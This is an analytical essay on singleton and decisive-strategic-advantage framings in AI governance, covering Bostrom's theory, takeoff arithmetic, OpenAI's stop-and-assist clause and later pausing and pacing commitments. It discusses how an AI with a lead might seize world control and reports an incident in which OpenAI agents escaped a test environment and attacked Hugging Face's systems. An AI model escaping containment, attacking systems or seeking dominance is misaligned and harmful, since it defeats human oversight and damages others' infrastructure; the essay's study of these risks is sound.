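# Singleton and decisive strategic advantage as framings in AI governance

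## What a singleton and a decisive strategic advantage are

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the whole world if it chose to. Both terms come from writing about the long-term future of humanity, and they entered AI governance because many of the field's early thinkers expected AI to be the most likely source of such a lead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) gives the usual account of the singleton. His *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive fields, defines decisive strategic advantage.

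The purpose of AI governance depends on whether one expects a single developer to pull far ahead of the rest. If so, governance has to address who that developer will be, what it intends and who could stop it, whereas if many developers stay close together, the task is to regulate an industry. Much of the early field expected a single leader, but between about 2018 and 2023 most AI governance work shifted to expecting many close competitors. Since 2024 the single-leader view has returned, in calls for a state-led American project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work) and in plans for rival states to deter one another from a bid for dominance.

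### One agency at the top

Bostrom took the word from set theory, where a singleton is a set with one member. In his definition, the agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. How far the domain extends depends on who is within reach. A world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were close enough to matter, and the universe could hold many singletons if they were too far apart to affect one another.

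A democratic world republic would be a singleton, and so would a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine that no other entity could threaten or thwart. Some of Bostrom's examples have no ruler. If every sufficiently advanced individual and culture came to hold the same basic values, the values and their holders together would count as an agency in his broad sense. A moral code that enforced itself could also be a singleton. The code would tell its followers to treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Once enough people followed it and could check who else did, outsiders would gain by joining, and eventually everybody would have joined. The code would be a singleton if it were detailed enough for world society to act in a coordinated way towards goals.

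So a world government in the ordinary sense is only one kind of singleton, and the definition does not require a singleton to be either oppressive or benevolent. It could contain a wide variety of agents pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their representatives could choose its goals. A machine singleton might look after a few background conditions, such as security, and go almost unnoticed in daily life. But LessWrong's *Singleton*, a reference entry on a discussion site that hosted much of this debate, also includes the possibility of a singleton that obliterates the civilization it took over.

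All the versions share the ability to solve global coordination problems, in which parties acting separately bring about a result that they would all rather avoid. Bostrom mentions arms races, which are costly even when they don't lead to war, and a race to colonize space that would burn up the resources the colonists were racing for, which the economist Robin Hanson had modelled. He also worries that evolutionary pressures could push a population towards something dreadful unless somebody changed what the environment rewards. His last example is extreme inequality, in which a single state, elite group or individual might gain a decisive technological advantage and use it to harm everyone else or grab enormous resources. A singleton set up beforehand could have spread the benefits more fairly. In Bostrom's note, a lone winner is therefore both one way a singleton might come about and one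 of the dangers that a well-made singleton would guard against.

But a singleton could also turn out bad. When a state turns bad, outside influences limit the damage. Competitors overtake a state that ruins its economy, or invade it. Some of its people leave, foreign inventions reach it, and the example of better-run countries encourages reform or revolution. A singleton has no outside world to provide these checks. As Bostrom puts it, "All the eggs are in one basket." Good surveillance and mind control techniques might also make a bad singleton permanent by preventing any internal challenge from forming. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies inside itself to reduce this risk. He also warns that creating a singleton by force while others still have significant power could be very damaging, as could trying to stop one from forming.

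Bostrom thought that Earth-originating intelligent life would eventually form a singleton. He called this the singleton hypothesis and judged it "more likely true than not". His main evidence is a trend toward larger political units, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. This evidence is rather thin, because the number of sovereign states also rose steeply as international bodies multiplied. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now. He is more careful about technology, and thinks surveillance and lie detection would help a singleton to form, while widespread cryptography would hinder the centralized kinds. The hypothesis specifies neither a date nor a route. A singleton could form through an AI breakthrough that puts one agency far ahead, or through gradual public support, perhaps after a catastrophe. He notes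 that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars.

### Having a lead, using it, and what comes after

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. A project can have this advantage without ever using it, and using it may not produce a singleton. People who talk about "winning the AI race" usually assume that a project will gain the advantage, use it, and thereby create a singleton, but these three assumptions rest on quite different evidence.

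A decisive strategic advantage is hard to get, and what it takes changes over time. According to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it. Several states now have enough nuclear weapons to devastate the world, but none could rule it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave rough economic figures in a discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. If the productivity of a team with a billion-dollar budget rose ten-thousandfold, the team would still account for only a modest fraction of world output, and after a thousandfold rise it would be smaller than the world's militaries. Another reader objected that a project might only need to overmatch the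 major armies, not outproduce everyone. Christiano replied that a rich new firm seems likelier to have its assets confiscated than to get away with seizing other people's. The route he found most realistic, though not very likely, was a sudden change in what counts as valuable that takes a company from holding 0.01% of the world's resources to holding 90%.

The closest historical case of a decisive strategic advantage, though not a clear one, is the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted from the first test in July 1945 to the Soviet test of August 1949. Bostrom says only that the United States perhaps had such an advantage, or could have gained one, in those years. In the discussion under Grace's post, one reader offered the monopoly as the standard example, arguing that unrestrained bombing of Soviet cities would have left America dominant. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered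 after losing a large part of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities would not have defeated it. American bombs of the period had yields of around 20 kilotons, and no missile could yet carry them across an ocean. The second reader seems to have the stronger argument for 1945, but the United States might have had a decisive advantage by 1948 if it had put everything into building bombs.

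The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to take over the world, whatever advantage the monopoly gave it. Bostrom recounts that Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both advocated launching or threatening a first strike. The government instead proposed the Baruch Plan in 1946, which would have put uranium mining and nuclear technology under an international agency and removed the great powers' vetoes in nuclear matters. Stalin refused because he could see that his side would be outvoted.

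Bostrom gives several reasons why humans with a large lead hold back. People and states seldom stake everything on a gamble, because a second fortune is worth less to them than the first. They follow moral rules and play social roles. They cannot foresee how a seizure of power would turn out, and revolutions have a poor record. Conspirators also have to fear one another. If 60 members of a group of 100 can disenfranchise the other 40, then 35 of the 60 can do the same to the other 25, and 20 of the 35 can do it to the other 15, so each of the original 100 has a reason to leave the existing rules alone. Finally, seizing power can bring heavy losses, and those from a nuclear war of conquest would have been almost unthinkable.

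He then argues that much of this might not restrain an AI that held the lead in its own right. A single unified agent has no fellow conspirators. It might value each additional resource as much as the one before, and it might foresee the consequences of acting more clearly than human military planners would. Humans with a big enough lead would also have less reason to hold back. He thinks a first strike would be much more tempting if one nation could disarm all the others at the press of a button, with nobody hurt. These are reasons to expect that a superintelligent power with a large lead would be more willing to use it than the United States was in 1946. They don't bear on how likely such a lead is.

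Using a lead also does not always produce a singleton. The holder might only stop its rivals from building one class of weapon, which falls well short of controlling taxation and territory everywhere, or it might try to form a singleton and fail. A singleton can also form without any lead, by treaty or by the spread of a moral code. The alternative is a multipolar outcome, in which several actors hold advanced AI and none can dominate the others. Bostrom thinks such a world might later merge into a singleton, and he does not consider it a comfortable option. Where digital workers are cheap to copy, wages fall towards the cost of running the machines. The share of income going to owners of capital, long about 30%, would then rise to nearly all of it. Total income would be vast, so people with savings or a generous government could do very well, but people with neither would have no way to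 earn a living. The population of digital minds could double in minutes until it filled the available hardware.

The difference matters for forecasting as well. After a singleton forms, what happens depends almost entirely on what it values. Forecasting a multipolar world also requires working out how the parties compete, and economics and game theory help somewhat with that.

### Takeoff speed and the gaps between rivals

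Whether anyone gets far enough ahead depends heavily on takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom starts the clock when a machine matches an ordinary adult with access to the usual books and tools, and stops it when the machine is vastly more capable than all of humanity combined. He sorts takeoffs by length:

- A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries. Governments can try things, train experts and negotiate treaties, and most preparations made beforehand go out of date as better ones appear.
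- A moderate takeoff lasts months or years. People have some chance to respond, but they have to do it with the institutions they already have.
- A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days (in a later chapter he stretches it to weeks). Nobody need notice anything until it is over, and all depends on what people set up in advance.

To judge which is most likely, he uses a relation in which the rate of change in intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort going into the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. People supply part of the design effort, and as the system improves, it supplies part too. The crossover is the point at which the system supplies most of the effort. After that, every gain in capability adds to the effort behind the next gain. This feedback drives an intelligence explosion,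 in which AI capability grows rapidly because AI does the AI research.

Two of Bostrom's calculations show how much the speed of growth depends on recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stays constant at k and the system supplies all the effort, then effort equals intelligence I, the equation is dI/dt = I/k, and growth is exponential. In the other case, people supply a constant effort c and capability doubles every eighteen months, which implies that recalcitrance has been falling in inverse proportion to intelligence. If it keeps falling in the same way once the system adds its own effort, then dI/dt = (c + I)I. After the crossover, where I equals c, the next doubling takes 7.5 months. Capability grows a thousandfold in just under eighteen months, and at eighteen months the formula gives infinity, so the assumption must fail before then. Bostrom offers both cases as illustrations. His conclusion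 that a fast or moderate takeoff looks more likely than a slow one is among the most disputed in the book. Grace already doubts it in *Superintelligence 6*, an earlier instalment of her reading group.

The length of a takeoff is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart the competitors are. For evidence on such gaps, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union competed to develop, and estimated how long after the leader the follower succeeded.

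| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | 1958 | 1957 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | 1961 | 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | 1970 | 1975 | 60 |

He calls the gaps very approximate, though the fission figure is accurate, since just over 49 months passed between the first American test on 16 July 1945 and the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. For the fusion bomb, the table lists years that are one apart but a gap of 36 months. That gap fits a count to the two-stage bomb that the Soviet Union tested in November 1955, rather than to its 1953 device, which got only part of its yield from fusion. The table also puts America four months ahead on intercontinental missiles, although the Soviet Union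 flew one successfully in August 1957, before any American one had covered its full range, so that row evidently refers to missiles ready for use.

Bostrom reads the table as showing that lags of a few months to a few years are typical, which is longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. But none of the lags he lists falls between four months and three years, so a "typical" lag of a year or two is an average of two quite different kinds of race. Six contests between two superpowers, most of them over large physical objects, are also a weak guide to software. Bostrom says that big software projects would be a closer comparison, but that their makers release them in instalments and their functions are hard to match up. His closest example of a pure idea is public-key cryptography, a method of sending secret messages without first sharing a key. Academics published the main techniques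 in 1976 and 1978, but British government cryptographers had known them since the early 1970s.

Followers tend to close such gaps by imitating the leader, helped by spying and by knowing that a thing can be done. Bostrom compares the follower to a racing cyclist sheltering behind the rider in front. But a rider who drops too far back loses the shelter, and a follower whose methods are a generation old may be unable to use the leader's discoveries.

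### A six-month lead in three takeoffs

Suppose the leading project is six months ahead of the next one, a gap well within the range of the table, and suppose that a takeoff multiplies capability a thousandfold. (The thousand is only there to make the arithmetic possible.)

If a project has a six-month lead and takeoff lasts three days, it finishes takeoff almost six months before its rival begins. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* describes going to sleep with China six months ahead and waking to find that it has fusion power, nanotechnology and starships, though the post doubts this could happen while computing power is often what holds AI back. For the rest of the six months, the leader is the only project to have completed takeoff. Whether another ever does depends on how the leader uses that time. If it does nothing, its rival catches up half a year later, and the lead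 may amount to no more than the American nuclear monopoly did.

If the takeoff lasts eighteen months, the two projects overlap for a year, and whether one pulls decisively ahead or both stay in contention depends on the shape of the growth curve. With steady exponential growth, the leader is ten times as capable as the follower throughout the overlap, which may not be enough for world domination if a state backs the follower. With the accelerating curve described above, the follower has not yet quadrupled its capability when the leader has multiplied its own by a thousand, so the leader is about 260 times as capable. Bostrom works through a similar case, a one-year takeoff with nine months to the crossover and three more to superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead finishes while its rival is still three months short of the crossover, and he thinks this would be a decisive advantage.

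If a takeoff lasts thirty years and growth is steady, a six-month lead makes the leader only about 12% more capable than the follower. Projects two or three years behind are also still competitive, so several would probably succeed together, which is the multipolar outcome. But if the accelerating curve is stretched over the same thirty years, the leader finishes about thirteen times as capable as the follower, because most of the growth comes in the last few months. Bostrom compares this to cyclists climbing a hill, where the gap opens when the one in front goes over the top. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues for the same possibility by analogy with historical cases. The most useful measure seems to be the length of the final stretch of rapid growth relative to the gap between the first two projects, which the terms "fast" and "slow" only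 roughly capture.

### What this suggested for governance

People who expected one project to pull ahead of all the others thought the future would depend on that project's aims and on whether it could control what it built. Their strategy was therefore to choose the leading project, influence it or constrain it. Choosing it meant putting talent and money behind a careful group, or getting other groups to stand aside for it. Influencing it meant securing commitments early, when they required little sacrifice. One example was the common good principle, Bostrom's rule that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity, which underlies OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a careful rival close to AGI. Some also asked what the winner should do with its first controllable AGI to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one, a step they later called a pivotal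 act.

Bostrom expected states to do most of the constraining of AI projects. He thought governments would nationalize any project on their territory that they believed was close to a takeoff, and that powerful states would steal, buy or destroy projects abroad. Tracking the leader would be fairly easy because it would mean watching a handful of the best-funded groups, while preventing all such work would require watching a great many small ones. He also distinguished the number of people who build a system from the number who control it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, mostly construction workers and building operators. The army directed them under a government that answered to an electorate of roughly a tenth of the world's adults. A small team might build a superintelligence controlled by a very large public, or a very large firm might build one controlled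 by a few owners.

A joint international project would best address that worry, but Bostrom is not hopeful about it. Countries built the International Space Station and the Large Hadron Collider together chiefly to share the cost. But a country that believed it could reach superintelligence alone would be tempted to try, and any member of a joint project could divert its results to a secret project at home.

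One weakness of the strategy appears in its own literature. Carl Shulman (2011), then at the Singularity Institute, an organization concerned with the risks of advanced AI, pointed out that small differences in research progress might produce massive military disparities in an intelligence explosion. States that believe this have a reason to pursue even very dangerous research in the hope of getting ahead. A stronger case for a decisive advantage therefore makes it harder to persuade anyone to stand aside. The strategy also assumes that outsiders can tell who is leading and that the leader will stay ahead long enough to be worth influencing.

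One can want strong global authority without expecting any project to win an AI race. In Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), a world is vulnerable if there is some level of technological development at which civilization almost certainly gets devastated by default. He imagines home biology kits that would let anyone with basic training kill millions, weapons that give a decisive advantage to whoever strikes first, and profitable processes that do ruinous harm to everyone else and are hard to regulate. His remedy is far more capable policing within countries and far stronger governance between them. AI could be one of the dangerous technologies, but the argument does not require it. States could create this authority on purpose, as the 2005 note allowed, and the objection about putting all the eggs in one basket would still fully apply.

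## OpenAI's promise to stop competing and help a leading project

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposes a common good principle that superintelligence should benefit all of humanity and serve widely shared ethical ideals. He wanted people to agree on it before one project pulled ahead, and hoped that researchers and companies would adopt it voluntarily and that states would later write it into law and treaty. In 2018 OpenAI, then a small nonprofit laboratory, went further by promising to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to AGI, and to help it. People call this promise the stop-and-assist or merge-and-assist clause.

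Bostrom's case for collaboration rests on a simple model of a race. Each team's performance is its capability minus the amount it devotes to safety, and the team with the highest performance builds the first AI. Suppose, for illustration, that two teams each have a capability of 10 and can devote up to 3 to safety. Whichever devotes slightly less wins, so each keeps cutting until both devote nothing. If one team instead has a capability of 14, it can devote the full 3, finish on 11, and still beat a rival that devotes nothing. A close race is therefore more dangerous than one with a big lead. Merging two teams also leaves room for safety, because neither has to worry that the other will cut safety to win.

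The danger also depends on how many teams compete, how much luck matters, and how much each team minds losing. Teams with the same aims have less reason to cut corners on safety, since a rival's victory would do them little harm. Bostrom adds that collaboration would make violent conflict over AI less likely, let teams share ideas about how to control AI, and probably spread the benefits more fairly.

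The model also suggests that any promise to stand aside would do the most good in a close race, but that is also when it is hardest to tell who is ahead.

### Sharing the winnings beforehand

Bostrom suggested a cheaper commitment, in which companies pledge to distribute to all of humanity any profits above some enormous figure, such as a trillion dollars a year. Hardly any firm expects to earn that much, so signing would cost almost nothing. States could make a similar pledge, for instance to share the excess if one country's output ever passed 90% of the world's.

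*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2020) develops this idea. Well before it had any windfall, a company would sign a binding commitment to donate a rising share of profits so large that only a transformative advance in AI could plausibly produce them. The thresholds are percentages of gross world product, so they rise as the world economy grows. As in an income tax, each rate applies only to the profit within its band.

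Under an illustrative schedule of the kind they describe, a company would pay nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the slice from 0.1% to 1%, 20% on the slice from 1% to 10%, and 50% on anything above that. If world output is $100 trillion, a company with profits of $200 billion would owe only $1 billion. A company with profits of $5 trillion would owe nothing on the first $100 billion, $9 billion on the next $900 billion, and $800 billion on the remaining $4 trillion, for a total of $809 billion, or about 16% of its profits.

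An obvious objection is that the clause would be hard to enforce. The company that owes the most would also be the one best able to move its profits elsewhere, delay payment or pressure the courts, and a company with a decisive strategic advantage would pay only if it wanted to. The clause also would not change the race, except that companies would have slightly less reason to take risks to win if the losers shared the prize.

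For some years OpenAI had an arrangement with a similar purpose. It capped what its investors could earn, and its nonprofit parent had a right to everything above the cap. In October 2025 the company became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, and the nonprofit gave up that right. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), which criticises the change, the nonprofit received a 26% stake worth about $130 billion and a warrant for more shares if the share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The critics worry that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed. The deal also makes the nonprofit a large shareholder in one competitor, whereas a windfall clause works the same way whichever company wins.

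### The founders' emails

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wanted someone other than Google to do it first, and he asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". The technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit, and the researchers would be paid like the staff of a successful start-up. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects this correspondence, which became public through OpenAI's blog posts and a lawsuit between the two men.

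A month later Altman proposed five people to govern the project: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. The five would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when that wasn't obvious. But the same email describes the mission as building the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", which Altman called the distributed version of the future and thought was the safest. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, another founder, gave Musk a draft answer for a journalist in which many agents with about the same capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check, a world in which being first wouldn't matter much.

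These two aims came into conflict in 2017, when the founders negotiated over a for-profit company that could raise far more money. Musk expected a majority of the shares and initial control, which he said would change quickly as the board grew. On 20 September Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, wrote that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, might create an "AGI dictatorship", and so thought it a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They also told Altman that they didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough, and the plan collapsed.

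On 31 January 2018 Musk told the others that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman's reply that evening comes closer than anything else in the emails to explaining the clause. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote, and he wanted OpenAI to publicize that it would not destroy the world in a close race. He listed this under keeping the moral high ground, which he called "our biggest tool". So the idea seems to have been meant to persuade and recruit people as well as to promote safety. The promise was most useful for persuasion and recruitment while OpenAI was far behind and had little to give up, though this doesn't make it insincere.

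### The clause, phrase by phrase

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018 (Willison, 2026). In it, OpenAI promises that if "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do", it will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would settle the details in "case-by-case agreements", and a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI made this promise because it fears that the late stages of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions, a concern that matches Bostrom's model.

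OpenAI didn't define *value-aligned*. The best guide to its meaning is the rest of the Charter, where OpenAI commits to using AGI for the benefit of all and to avoiding uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". So a rival might be very careful about accidents and still not qualify because OpenAI distrusted its plans for the power it would gain. This was a real possibility in 2018, when Google was the obvious leader and the founders had told one another how much they feared a DeepMind victory. An unconditional promise to help the leader could have meant helping the rival OpenAI had set out to beat.

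The Charter names no outside judge, which leaves the decision to OpenAI, the party with the most to lose from finding that a rival qualifies. OpenAI's nonprofit board is the obvious body to decide, because it has a duty to the mission. But *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' assessment from late 2026, reports that nine of its eleven directors also sit on the board of the for-profit company. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit board's safety and security committee, and Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher whose estimates of what it would take to dominate the world appeared in the previous section. Christiano joined in September 2026.

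Whether a project is close to AGI depends on the definition, and the Charter uses a demanding one, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Read literally, that includes a good deal of physical work, so a system that did most office jobs better than people might still not count. The two-year trigger is also only an example, because the Charter gives better-than-even odds of success within two years as what a typical condition "might be".

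It also matters which project is ahead. If OpenAI gives a rival a 55% chance of reaching AGI within two years and itself a 60% chance, the example trigger is met, but OpenAI has no clear duty to stop because it doesn't expect the rival to get there "before we do". If it instead gives the rival a 45% chance and itself 10%, the rival is far ahead, but OpenAI could keep competing because 45% isn't better than even. The clause applies most clearly when AGI is near and OpenAI has already fallen well behind, which is when its help would be least useful.

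"Stop competing" could mean anything from ending a particular training run to withdrawing ChatGPT, and "assisting" could mean sending researchers, computing power, money or research results. The case-by-case agreements were meant to settle this, but the rival might not want the help, or might refuse conditions on what it did with the AGI. OpenAI made no promise about what it would do in that case. The Charter also says that OpenAI must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities to be effective, and that advocacy alone would not be enough. If OpenAI stays far enough ahead, the promise will seldom apply, because other projects will seldom come close to building AGI first.

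### Amodei's part in it, and Microsoft's

Much of what is known about the clause's early history comes from a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, published in April 2026 and summarized in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). They drew on memos by Sutskever and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI before he left to found a rival, Anthropic. According to Tech Brew's account of the investigation, the notes show that Amodei argued for a clause that would make OpenAI stop competing with a rival that was closer to building AGI safely, and give that rival its resources. Keeping the clause was his top safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019, but as the deal closed, he found that Microsoft could veto any such merger.

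If that is right, OpenAI gave an investor the power to block a large part of the promise within about a year of publishing it. A veto over a merger wouldn't have prevented OpenAI from stopping its own competing work, but it would have made helping the leading project much harder. However, the evidence comes from the notes of one participant, who now runs a competitor. Microsoft and OpenAI have also rewritten their agreement since 2019, so the veto may no longer exist.

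This veto is easy to confuse with a separate clause between the two companies, under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. That clause did not address helping a rival build AGI. Willison traced it through several versions and concluded that it appeared to end on 27 April 2026.

### Had OpenAI already met its own trigger?

In March 2026 a commentator named Lumiste argued that OpenAI had met its own condition for standing aside and should do so. The argument depends on AGI being more likely than not within two years and on a careful, well-intentioned rival being ahead. The timing is plausible given the founders' own expectations. In January 2018 Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years, which would put the start of a two-year window at about 2026. The obvious candidate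 for the rival was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had started and which presented safety as its main purpose.

There are three good replies to this. Someone can think AGI could arrive within two years without giving it better-than-even odds, especially on the Charter's definition. The lead among the top companies was also small and changed hands (a later section gives the record), so it was hard to show that Anthropic would get there "before we do". And the companies had just disagreed in public about values. Desmarais (2026) reports in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* that Anthropic refused in February to give the Trump administration unfettered access to its AI for military use, and that OpenAI signed its own deal with the Department of War on 28 February. Someone sympathetic to Anthropic would call the refusal evidence of good values, but OpenAI could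 hardly be expected to agree.

Helping Anthropic would also have left Google and several others in the race. In Bostrom's model, merging two teams out of five doesn't end the pressure to cut corners, although it might give the merged team a large enough lead to allow more safety work. OpenAI seems to have written the Charter for a race with one clear leader, and the case for standing aside is much weaker when four other companies would carry on.

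Lumiste's argument probably doesn't show that OpenAI broke its word, because the promise is worded so loosely that OpenAI could deny almost any claim that the condition had been met. OpenAI has less excuse for leaving outsiders unable to tell whether it had ever considered the question. In its September report, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm that it was still committed to stop-and-assist and to describe what it had done to prepare.

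### Whether the promise still stands

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April 2026, sets out five principles to guide OpenAI's work: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. None of them commits OpenAI to stop competing and help a leading project. Under resilience, Altman writes that "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone", and that he expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before it goes further. This keeps the idea that a race might need to slow down, but the laboratories would slow down together and none would drop out.

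Altman's reasons go back to the worry about dictatorship. He writes that either a small handful of companies will hold power in the future by controlling superintelligence, or people will hold it in a decentralized way, and he much prefers the latter. Desmarais also quotes a personal blog post from that month in which Altman said AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the answer was "for no one to have the ring". Promising to help one project reach AGI first, even a careful rival's, fits badly with that view.

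Desmarais reported the change under a heading saying that OpenAI would no longer step aside, which goes further than the evidence. Altman didn't announce that the new principles replaced the Charter, although under the principle of adaptability he promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change. In its June 2026 public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by the five new principles, but the Charter, including the stop-and-assist clause, was still on its website in August.

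The OpenAI Charter was public partly because the company had agreed to publish it. In October 2025, OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object to its restructuring, and it signed a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025). Under paragraph 4, the new public benefit corporation (PBC) "will publish" the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission".

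Not For Private Gain reads this as a duty to adopt the Charter's principles, and quotes a lawyer in the Delaware Attorney General's office who called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". The California wording is weaker. The explicit duty is to publish, and the part about using the principles describes the document. Not For Private Gain concedes that the clause would bind the company only if it were in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, the founding legal document filed in Delaware, and it isn't there.

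Paragraph 19 of the memorandum requires OpenAI's nonprofit to give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to certain changes in "the PBC Delaware charter". That phrase means the certificate of incorporation, not the OpenAI Charter, so the paragraph doesn't require notice before OpenAI edits the stop-and-assist clause. If the company took the Charter down altogether, California could bring a plain breach of paragraph 4 to the San Francisco court that the memorandum names for disputes, but its case would be much harder if the company kept the Charter up and ignored the clause.

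Two other paragraphs might matter more if OpenAI ever had to decide whether to stand aside. On safety and security issues, the directors of the public benefit corporation must consider only the mission, not the stockholders' financial interests. A decision to stand aside because a race had become dangerous could well be such an issue, and the directors would have to ignore investors' losses. But if they treated it as business strategy, they could weigh those losses, and according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has not said publicly how it distinguishes the two. The nonprofit must also approve any sale of the company's material assets, so a transfer of OpenAI's resources to a rival might need its consent.

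On the evidence, then, OpenAI has neither withdrawn the promise nor shown any sign of planning to carry it out.

### Pauses that depend on a lead

Other companies' promises also came to depend on their position in the race. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, no longer commits Anthropic to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The newsletter Transformer reported the change in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful developer can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

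This is how a team would behave in Bostrom's model. A team with a capability of 14 has room for safety precautions that a team with a capability of 10 and an equal rival doesn't. The argument for the change is serious, because a pause that gives a reckless competitor the lead might well leave the world worse off. But the change removes the commitment in the situation Bostrom thought most dangerous. It also gives a company that wants to be careful a reason to seek a big lead first, an ambition likely to alarm other companies and governments.

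OpenAI put a related condition in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. The April 2025 version lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI commits to first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

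Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and a third company are within two months of one another, and each has a model it considers dangerous. Anthropic has no significant lead, so its policy doesn't oblige it to pause. OpenAI may not judge either rival to be both well-intentioned and ahead, in which case it has no reason to stand aside. If the third company releases its model with weak safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. None of the companies has slowed down, even though each has kept its promises.

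Companies do sometimes slow down alone. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards. In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and it later acknowledged that this had hurt it competitively. Kolter has also testified that his committee twice formally asked for a delay to a model's release. These pauses were short and came after something had gone wrong or a reviewer had asked for time, so they don't show whether a company would give up its place in the race.

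### Slowing together

Companies that find it too risky to slow down alone might agree to slow down together. In 2026 an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* argued for a common pace, and on 12 September Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies, gives his two main reasons. AI was beginning to speed up the development of its successors, leaving safety research less time to catch up between generations of models, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown that existing safeguards were not good enough.

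Amodei called for companies first to let independent evaluators work inside them, with access much like an employee's. The industry would then coordinate its pace, and cooperation between countries would follow. He did not ask anyone to halt development. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for anyone else. Altman and Musk supported the call the same day, and according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026), Hassabis endorsed a version of it within hours. Eight years earlier, Musk and Brockman had written to each other about how to avoid losing to Hassabis.

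Altman gave more detail some days later. According to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he warned that humanity might lose control of the future to AI and that one person or company might use a very powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else. He wrote that pacing does not mean stopping but does mean accepting slower progress than would otherwise be possible. OpenAI had begun to write a safety case, a structured argument that a step is safe, before large training runs that it expected to raise a model's capabilities significantly. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a program in which four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside.

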